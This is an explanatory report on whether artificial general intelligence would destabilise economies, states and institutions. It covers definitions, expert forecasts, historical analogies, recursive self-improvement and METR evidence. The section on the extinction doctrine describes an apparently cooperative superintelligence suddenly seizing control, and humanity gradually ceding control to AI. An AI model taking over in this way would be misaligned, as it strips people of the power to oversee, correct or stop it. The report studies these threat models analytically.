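# Would artificial general intelligence destabilise the world, and how does that belief shape AI developers' strategies?

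## AGI and where the claim of instability comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, with some autonomy. Many of the people trying to build it believe that AGI, if it can be built, would destabilise economies, relations between states and public institutions too severely for their usual means of correction to contain. This claim, called "the premise" here, is decades older than the companies developing AGI. Some developers respond to it by hurrying to build AGI first, and others by asking for a slower pace. Critics think the premise is wrong, exaggerated or convenient for firms that sell AI.

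### What the terms mean

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that a survey from two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team announced in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but denied that this counted as general intelligence.

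Much of the variation among definitions of AGI comes from which humans the system is compared with. A definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes, requires only the level of a typical human across most professions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require the level of the most competent humans. Companies also provide many definitions, and according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), these get mixed up with the features of whatever model the company offers.

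Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses his own term, "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

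Powerful AI in this sense is well above the threshold for AGI. The number of copies may matter more for stability than their Nobel-level ability, because a single machine with the mind of a capable adult would add one worker to the world, while millions of fast ones would amount to a new population.

Whether a model such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, which are drawn from a leading psychological theory of human cognition and weighted equally. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Its total of 57 per cent was some way short of AGI by this measure, though up from 27 per cent for GPT-4, released in 2023.

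Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reached the opposite verdict about language models of much the same generation, arguing in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they considered several tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several domains, both of which current models had achieved. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which the four do not require of a machine because hardly any human makes them. People also have false memories and know little about most subjects, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

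The two groups largely agree on what the machines can do but disagree over which abilities are part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing new experience as a core ability, whereas Chen and his co-authors think requiring instant learning sets a stricter standard than people apply to one another. Hendrycks and colleagues have the stronger case here, since an ordinary adult can remember what happened the day before. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, also objects to the comment's wording, saying it shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

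Under a stricter definition, experts expect AGI to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

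Depending on the definition, AGI is already here, was a little over halfway here in 2025, or is due around the middle of the century. The premise that AGI would destabilise the world also depends on the definition. If Chen and his co-authors are right, the world has had AGI for some time without being destabilised, so either AGI of that kind is not destabilising or its effects are slow to arrive. People who hold the premise usually have something closer to Amodei's powerful AI in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

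### Why the question has an "if" in it

In late 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents that pursue a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. That same month AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That figure passed three hours in the spring, and Todd thought it was on track to reach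 six hours by the end of the year. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal by employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song notes that agents also find and exploit security flaws in real software. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Todd adds that large effects on economic output and employment have not appeared.

None of this establishes when AGI in the more demanding senses will arrive. The premise is conditional, so people who expect AGI next year and people who expect it in 2060 can still debate what it would do. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be very near, but concedes that AI may advance much more slowly.

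In early 2025, it looked more doubtful that AGI would arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, had convened 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of the field and surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The panel listed what it considered fundamental weaknesses of these systems: poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and no structured memory of past episodes. Fortune (2025) compared the result with company leaders' forecasts and found that most academics agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who denied that larger language models alone would reach human level.

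The survey has two weaknesses. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 per cent of them answered the one on AI with a physical body, so the 76 per cent probably describes only those who chose to answer about AGI. "Scaling up current approaches" can also be read in different ways. Todd credits the progress since the survey to four things: initial training on large bodies of data, further training by trial and reward, more computing time for each answer, and better software around the model for carrying out long tasks. A respondent who had only the first in mind could fairly say that the approach has changed.

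Even so, the doubters' view of AI has held up poorly. They considered long tasks a fundamental weakness, but that is where models appear to have improved fastest. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median answer was about 2054, but an apparent solution arrived in less than two years. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off, and that AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

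That record is a reason to treat the median of 2050 with some care. The same experts forecast that METR's measure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey. Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligence was possible within the next year.

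Opinion on what to do may have changed too. In the AAAI survey, 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, although 82 per cent wanted any AGI developed by a private company to be under public control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so they do not establish a trend, but the second suggests that support for slowing or stopping is not limited to a fringe.

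### From Good to the companies

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how machine intelligence could grow rapidly. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it stayed controllable. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, draws attention to that condition and doubts that recent results demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The process Good described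 is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of making better AI.

For decades AI researchers mostly avoided such speculation. The field had promised too much and lost credibility in several "winters", and according to AAAI, researchers learned not to talk about the distant future and left that to philosophers. There were exceptions, such as a panel that an earlier AAAI president commissioned to consider what might follow if machines reached or passed human abilities. But a philosopher, Nick Bostrom, wrote the book that gave the subject its present shape.

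Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced Good's term "ultraintelligence" with "superintelligence". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the definition as any intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical domains, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom linked two fears that have been paired since. One is that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The other is that the superintelligence might pursue goals its makers never intended.

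The companies inherited both the ambition and the fears. OpenAI's 2018 charter already treated AGI as something that had to be made to benefit all of humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes several later texts of the same kind. The founders of Safe Superintelligence announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which turned Bostrom's first fear into a reason to invest.

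By 2026 people in the industry commonly voiced this premise. Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its social and political systems may lack the maturity to wield it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatures are stronger evidence that the belief is widespread among people close to the work than that it is true.

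### Three families of expert opinion

People who expect AGI to matter a great deal can still disagree about what will happen. Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' public statements into three doctrines, which differ on how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can keep it under control.

The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power. Its adherents expect AI to take over most AI research, after which the leader's systems will improve themselves faster than any rival's and even a small lead will become impossible to close. They expect the leader to then use its AI for weapons, cyberattacks and defences against nuclear missiles, until it can disarm its opponents with little harm to itself. This assumes that the operators stay in control of their AI. The doctrine implies that the approach to superintelligence would be extremely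 dangerous, because every other state could see what losing would mean, but that the order that followed might last a very long time. Amadori and colleagues add that even the winning state might not remain stable at home.

Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this forecast but reject its assumption that a superintelligence could be controlled. They argue that the techniques for keeping one obedient will not be ready in time, and that nobody could recover control from something so capable. A system that had seemed cooperative could take over suddenly, or people could gradually hand over control as AI replaces them in one economic, political and social function after another. In either case, adherents expect humanity to die out or permanently lose its power to decide. On this view, it hardly matters who wins the competition, and the competition itself adds to the danger by shortening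 the time for safety work.

According to the replacement doctrine, AI will do much of the work that people do now, faster and more cheaply, but will neither produce a weapon that lets one state prevail over all others nor end human civilisation. Its adherents expect slower progress than those of the other two doctrines. Some expect only partial automation, while others expect people to take part in the economy chiefly as owners and consumers. This doctrine comes closest of the three to denying that AGI would be destabilising, since societies might absorb most of the changes it predicts. But its adherents' views vary widely, and the more pessimistic fear mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and power, and manipulation on a scale that could break a political system from within. They can therefore find AGI destabilising while rejecting both world domination and extinction.

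Few experts fit neatly into one category, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues hold that superintelligence could put one state above all others or take that position itself. Amodei appears among the proponents of the dominance doctrine because he hopes democracies can turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, but he also writes at length about other dangers and allows that some or all of them may never materialise.

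Expert forecasts are similarly hedged. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated the likely importance of AI in 2040 on a scale that runs up to the rise of humans. On average, experts thought AI would most likely rank with electricity, giving that outcome a 35 per cent chance. They gave about a one-in-three chance to something larger, with 24 per cent for AI ranking with agriculture and 11 per cent for it ranking with the rise of humans. These levels do not map exactly onto the doctrines, and a technology can be momentous without being destabilising.

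## What it means for a technology to be destabilising

Testing whether artificial general intelligence would destabilise the world requires a way to tell large changes from changes that break a system, and ecologists have useful terms for this. *Resilience, adaptability and transformability in social-ecological systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) defines resilience as a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. The paper uses the metaphor of a landscape, which is easiest to picture as a ball resting in a basin. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over the rim into another basin, where it stays.

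Disruption is large change that a system absorbs while it goes on working, as when a ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back. Destabilisation is change that the system's normal means of correction cannot contain, so the system fails or moves to a different order, as when the ball goes over the rim. A society's means of correction include elections, courts, welfare payments, interest rates and diplomacy.

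Whether a shock destabilises a country depends on the country's condition as well as the size of the shock. A country with sound finances and trusted courts may absorb a shock that would bring down one already close to collapse. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an online paper that opposes the present race to AGI, relies partly on this point, describing core institutions as increasingly weak and international tension as already high.

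The order that follows a destabilising technology need not be worse than the one before it, so someone could expect AGI to be destabilising and still hope for a good result. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) treats AGI as a pressure that drives societies towards a new regime, and leaves open whether institutions can adapt quickly enough to get there without catastrophic loss.

### States, economies and institutions

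Writers on AGI usually have war in mind when they discuss stability. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines how competition for AGI could affect relations between states. Its editors, from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, note in a footnote that "stability" in the papers generally refers to conflict between states, and that AGI could profoundly affect economies and institutions without causing such conflict.

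The theory of stability between states comes from the Cold War. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that fear of a surprise attack could itself bring one about. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's, firing first may be an advantage, and each side knows that the other can see this. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* defines it as a state in which the parties to a confrontation have no incentive to pre-empt or escalate. This definition is not limited to nuclear weapons. Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build up forces. Strategic stability combines crisis stability and arms-race stability.

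Acton (2013) argues in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move existing missiles within months or build new ones over several years. Acton would reserve the term "strategic stability" for responses to the fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first. That is too narrow for AGI, because it would leave out a state that bombed a rival's data centres for fear of being much weaker in five years. This report uses "strategic stability" to mean that rival states have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms, whatever weapons are involved.

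An economy is stable if it recovers from shocks to output, employment and prices. Institutions such as governments, courts and elections are stable if they keep producing decisions that the losers accept, and can find and repair their own mistakes. A country can have one kind of stability without the others. For example, the nuclear balance held while the Soviet economy declined and the Soviet state broke up.

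Instability in one area can also spread to others. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Polanyi (1944) traced the effects of unemployment in countries on the gold standard, which fixed the value of their currencies. A government could pay for public works, or banks could lend more, but either might weaken the currency. A strong state might then seek colonies and foreign markets to relieve the pressure. Polanyi thought that the economy, domestic politics and international relations each tended towards its own balance, and that failure to reach balance in one spread to the others. If he was right, separate forecasts for jobs, war and government will miss some of the danger.

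### Electricity, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare past technologies by how broad and extreme their effects were and whether anyone could undo them. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could reverse it, even with the necessary knowledge and resources. They leave the question of how quickly AI might transform society for further research, but the historical cases suggest that speed matters a great deal.

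Electrification was disruptive and irreversible and changed almost every part of life, but it did not destabilise the societies that adopted it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that removing electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. But firms and workers had about forty years to adjust to it. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, electric motors date from the 1880s but did not raise factory productivity until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

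The industrial revolution is a harder case. It took about a century in Britain, from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, but Polanyi argued that the speed of a change should be judged against how quickly people can adjust to it, not by how many years it takes. *The Great Transformation* develops this idea from an earlier upheaval, the enclosures, in which English landowners took over common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture. The Crown resisted from the 1490s to the 1640s but failed to stop the enclosures, and later historians dismissed its laws as futile. Polanyi replied that the laws had slowed the process until the dispossessed could find other ways to live. The evidence for this is mixed, since Polanyi also reports that landowners packed juries with their servants, and that a lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single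 furrow across a field.

No comparable brake existed when the factories came. Polanyi describes an avalanche of social dislocation, even though production soared and wages on the whole rose for another century. Protection came later, through factory laws, trade unions and social insurance. By the definition above, the industrial revolution destabilised the old economic order, which never returned, but Parliament and the courts adapted and survived. But according to Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals*, Polanyi's book ultimately aimed to explain fascism as a continuing consequence of society's reaction against the unregulated market. A causal chain that long is difficult to test, but it suggests that society's attempts to correct a disruption can also do damage.

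Nuclear weapons arrived quickly. The United States first used them in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. They mainly affected war and diplomacy, a much narrower range than electricity did, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. They also produced the instability that Schelling described. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. According to Acton, this seems to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba. In 1969 China's defence minister put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack.

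No state has ever used nuclear weapons because it feared that an attack was coming. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, attributes the nuclear peace to each side's ability to retaliate after being hit. States worked to secure that ability by putting missiles on submarines and on mobile launchers that an enemy would struggle to find. Nuclear weapons overturned one international order and then helped to sustain another. They show that a technology with narrow uses can be destabilising, and that deliberate choices about how to deploy it can restore stability.

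All three changes were practically irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not make a technology destabilising. The electrical and industrial cases differ more in whether people had time and help to adjust.

### A toy model of displacement

Polanyi's comparison of two rates is close to being an equation. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share *s* of all workers loses its place each year, and that displaced workers find new places at a yearly rate *a*. If *D* is the share of workers still displaced, then each year

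change in *D* = *s* − *aD*

The stock of displaced workers stops growing when as many people leave it as join it, which happens at *D* = *s*/*a*.

If *a* is 0.5, half of those displaced at the start of a year find jobs during it. If 2 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year, the displaced share of the workforce is 2 per cent after one year, 3 per cent after two and 3.5 per cent after three, and it settles at 4 per cent. If 10 per cent lose their jobs each year, it settles at 20 per cent. Both results are stable in the mathematical sense, but a government that copes easily with 4 per cent might not survive 20 per cent. The model does not specify how much displacement a government can survive.

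If *s* keeps growing and *a* does not, the stock never settles. When *s* rises by one percentage point a year, the stock ends up rising by two. This cannot go on for ever, since only people with jobs can lose them. In a model that allows for this, the stock settles at *s*/(*s* + *a*) with a constant *s*, or about 17 per cent instead of 20, but a growing *s* still pushes it towards the whole workforce.

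Slower adaptation does as much harm as faster displacement. If *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the simple model's 20 per cent becomes 40. AI could slow adaptation by taking the new jobs as well as the old ones. A large number of displaced people could also slow it by overwhelming the training schemes and public budgets that would otherwise help them, leaving more people displaced and slowing adaptation further. Governments can try to lower *s*, as the Tudor Crown did, or to raise *a* through retraining and public works.

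### Before AGI and after it

Instability could begin before anyone has AGI. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports a warning from Jim Mitre of RAND that the pursuit of AGI could start an arms race, as countries rush to be first, and make miscalculation more likely. Leaders need only believe that AGI is near to enter such a race, or even go to war over it, so both could happen even if AGI were decades away or impossible to build.

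The dangers of AGI's existence depend instead on what the systems can do. Mitre told the US Senate that if someone could summon a million programmers at the touch of a button, each as capable as the best 1 per cent of humans, it would probably upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace significantly. The premise that AGI would destabilise the world, strictly stated, is about the effects of its existence, so a tense race between the United States and China would not by itself confirm it.

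In practice the boundary may be hard to find. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with more and more separate dangers along the way, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI well short of human level could irreversibly change policing or warfare. The distinction still matters for policy because measures against one danger can worsen another, as Mitre also warned. For example, Kreps thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI and sees some merit in shortening it, but doing so would leave less time to prepare for AGI itself.

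### The premise as an argument

The case for the premise has three steps and a conclusion:

1. AGI would affect many domains at once.
2. The resulting change would outrun adaptation.
3. The resulting harms would not correct themselves.
4. Therefore, AGI would be destabilising.

Keep The Future Human makes all three claims. It lists a dozen harms, from mass unemployment to the end of democracy, and expects labour markets to change on a timescale "far too short for society to adjust". The conclusion follows almost by definition from the second and third claims. The first claim, about breadth, is a reason to believe the other two, because a system under strain usually gets relief from the parts that are unaffected. Farm workers who lost their living could move to factory jobs, and a government can support one failing region with taxes from the others. Neither remedy works well if every sector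 and region is in trouble at once.

Mazarr expects AGI's effects to come unevenly enough for societies to deal with them a few at a time. If so, the claim that AGI would affect many domains at once is false. In Mazarr's view, biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions involve too much complexity and chance for greater intelligence to produce proportionate results, and even a successful discovery has to be validated and manufactured. AGI is broad by definition, so the unevenness would have to be in what people can do with it. Even then, AGI could still be destabilising, because nuclear weapons destabilised relations between states while affecting far fewer domains.

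The second step would be refuted if AGI still spread slowly into use after it was on sale. Narayanan argues that adoption happens at human speed because organisations, business models and laws have to change first. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, those who expect rapid adoption reply that AGI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, so the historical pattern would no longer hold. That may be true, but their position is weakened because no measurement of today's AI could count against it. Faster adaptation would also refute the second step. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), includes states' ability to understand and adapt to change among the things that AI may affect. In the toy model, AGI might raise *a* as well as *s*.

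The third step would fail if early harms led to effective remedies before the damage became too great. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that societies may accept slower growth in AI capabilities once they have suffered conspicuous harm, and points to tools such as licensing and compulsory incident reports. But it adds that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that failures in complex, tightly connected systems often begin with an organisation's decisions, which a technical repair would not address. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues more generally that societies have long coped with their contradictions through delay and gradual adjustment, and that AGI would remove the margin for error that made this possible.

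*Keep The Future Human* proposes asking of each harm, among other things, whether existing systems and institutions would effectively prevent it. Often they would not, but this alone does not establish the third step, because societies can build new protections, as they did when they introduced factory laws and social insurance after the first mills opened. Supporters of the premise have to show that societies could not build new protections in time, or that some harms, such as a major war or a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave nobody able to build them.

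## Whether AI would change the world faster than societies can adapt

How quickly AGI would change the world depends on how fast AI improves and how fast people adopt it. Those who expect adaptation to fail usually start with improvement, because AI might take over AI research. Adoption is the more common starting point for those who expect societies to cope, since even a highly capable model changes little until firms, governments and households reorganise around it.

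### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement begins when engineers at an AI company use the current model for ordinary work, such as writing code and running experiments, and so finish its successor sooner. The successor is better at this work and takes on more of it, so the model after that arrives sooner still. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even where people still do almost all the work, or where the gains quickly dwindle instead of leading to an intelligence explosion.

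Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, because each doubling of input then more than doubles the workforce available for the next one.

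If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling of input takes a year, software quality rises in that year by a factor of 2 to the power 1.2, or about 2.3, and so does the number of AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work, which the larger workforce finishes in 10.4 months. The one after that takes 9.1 months, and the tenth takes 3.5 months. All ten take just under six years and leave the software about 4,000 times as good as at the start.

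If *r* is instead 0.8, the first year raises quality by a factor of only 1.7, so the next doubling of input takes 13.8 months, and the tenth takes three and a half years. Ten doublings take about twenty years and improve the software 256-fold, but progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both cases. They give roughly even odds that software research alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

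### Software, chips and factories

AI could also design better chips, and robots could build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of this work AI must automate before progress takes off. They measure the room for growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) and call their figures very rough.

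| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All of the above, plus building and running chip factories | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³ times |

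The most likely kind of intelligence explosion is also the slowest to start. In the most gradual scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories multiply. Governments would almost certainly notice so much construction. In the fastest scenario, software efficiency grows a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. Even this is slower than the transition in minutes, hours or days that Bostrom once discussed. Davidson and colleagues consider a transition that fast very unlikely, because chips are limited and training a leading model takes about three months.

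In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Forethought, the research institute that published the paper, asks readers in a summary to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 arriving within ten years. It considers this likely even on conservative assumptions, partly because the cognitive labour that AI can supply is growing more than twentyfold a year. At that pace, the factory owners who took forty years to reorganise around electric motors would have had to do it in four.

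However, discovery takes more than labour. A research staff twenty times larger would still need laboratories, patients for its clinical trials and time for the trials to run. The forecast is more plausible for mathematics and software than for medicine or materials.

### Obstacles to an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume growth rates without adequately supporting them. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and physical limits constrain hardware. Extra computing power has also tended to bring less than proportionate gains in performance. Rendall and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, say Thorstad's paper may be among the strongest arguments against one.

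*r* already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, so that difficulty alone does not settle whether progress would speed up. Ord notes that improving chips has taken more and more research labour, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research input has still produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a company cannot copy chips as it copies software. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the number of chips is fixed, ten times as much labour then produces only about three times as much progress.

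Ord described another limit in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI. He said that each halving of a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. By that measure, the trillionfold gain that Davidson and colleagues think software could provide would halve the error only twice. They count the same gain as four leaps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both descriptions could be right, since a small fall in error can make a model far more useful. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's, so it is doubtful whether anyone can say that AI is "improving exponentially".

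Ord's own paper examines a mathematical oddity in models of this kind. When *r* = 1.2, each doubling of input takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Few if any researchers believe this would happen. Ord traces the result to equations that treat improvement as continuous, whereas each turn of a real loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of turns fit into any period, and progress stays finite however much each turn adds.

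The time each round of improvement takes varies between feedback loops. An AI agent might rewrite the software around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the time per round to reach a minimum in each loop. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off. It might level off well short of a perfect reasoner, because the training data or the design of the models could limit further improvement.

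A finite intelligence explosion could still overwhelm institutions. Toby Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he says he thinks recursive self-improvement probably will not cause an explosion, though he considers the possibility credible.

### What time horizons measure

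METR's time horizons are the most widely shared evidence of how fast AI is improving. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, AI agents attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert. The horizon is usually the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

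The trend is clearer than any single result. When METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took eight hours or longer, so few tasks could test the best models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, but that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its calculations, and correcting it lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent.

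Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and some that require judgement. AI did much worse on the tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. This matters for recursive self-improvement because nobody can check the choice of a research direction so quickly. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model completes one kind of task with perfect reliability.

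Work inside AI companies looks harder for AI than METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own research. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently.

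If time horizons on real work doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October, so the gap is widening. Four months is a short period for inferring a trend, but Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon on a test can do 27 hours of a researcher's work.

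### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has also tried to measure recursive self-improvement directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined the company's data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

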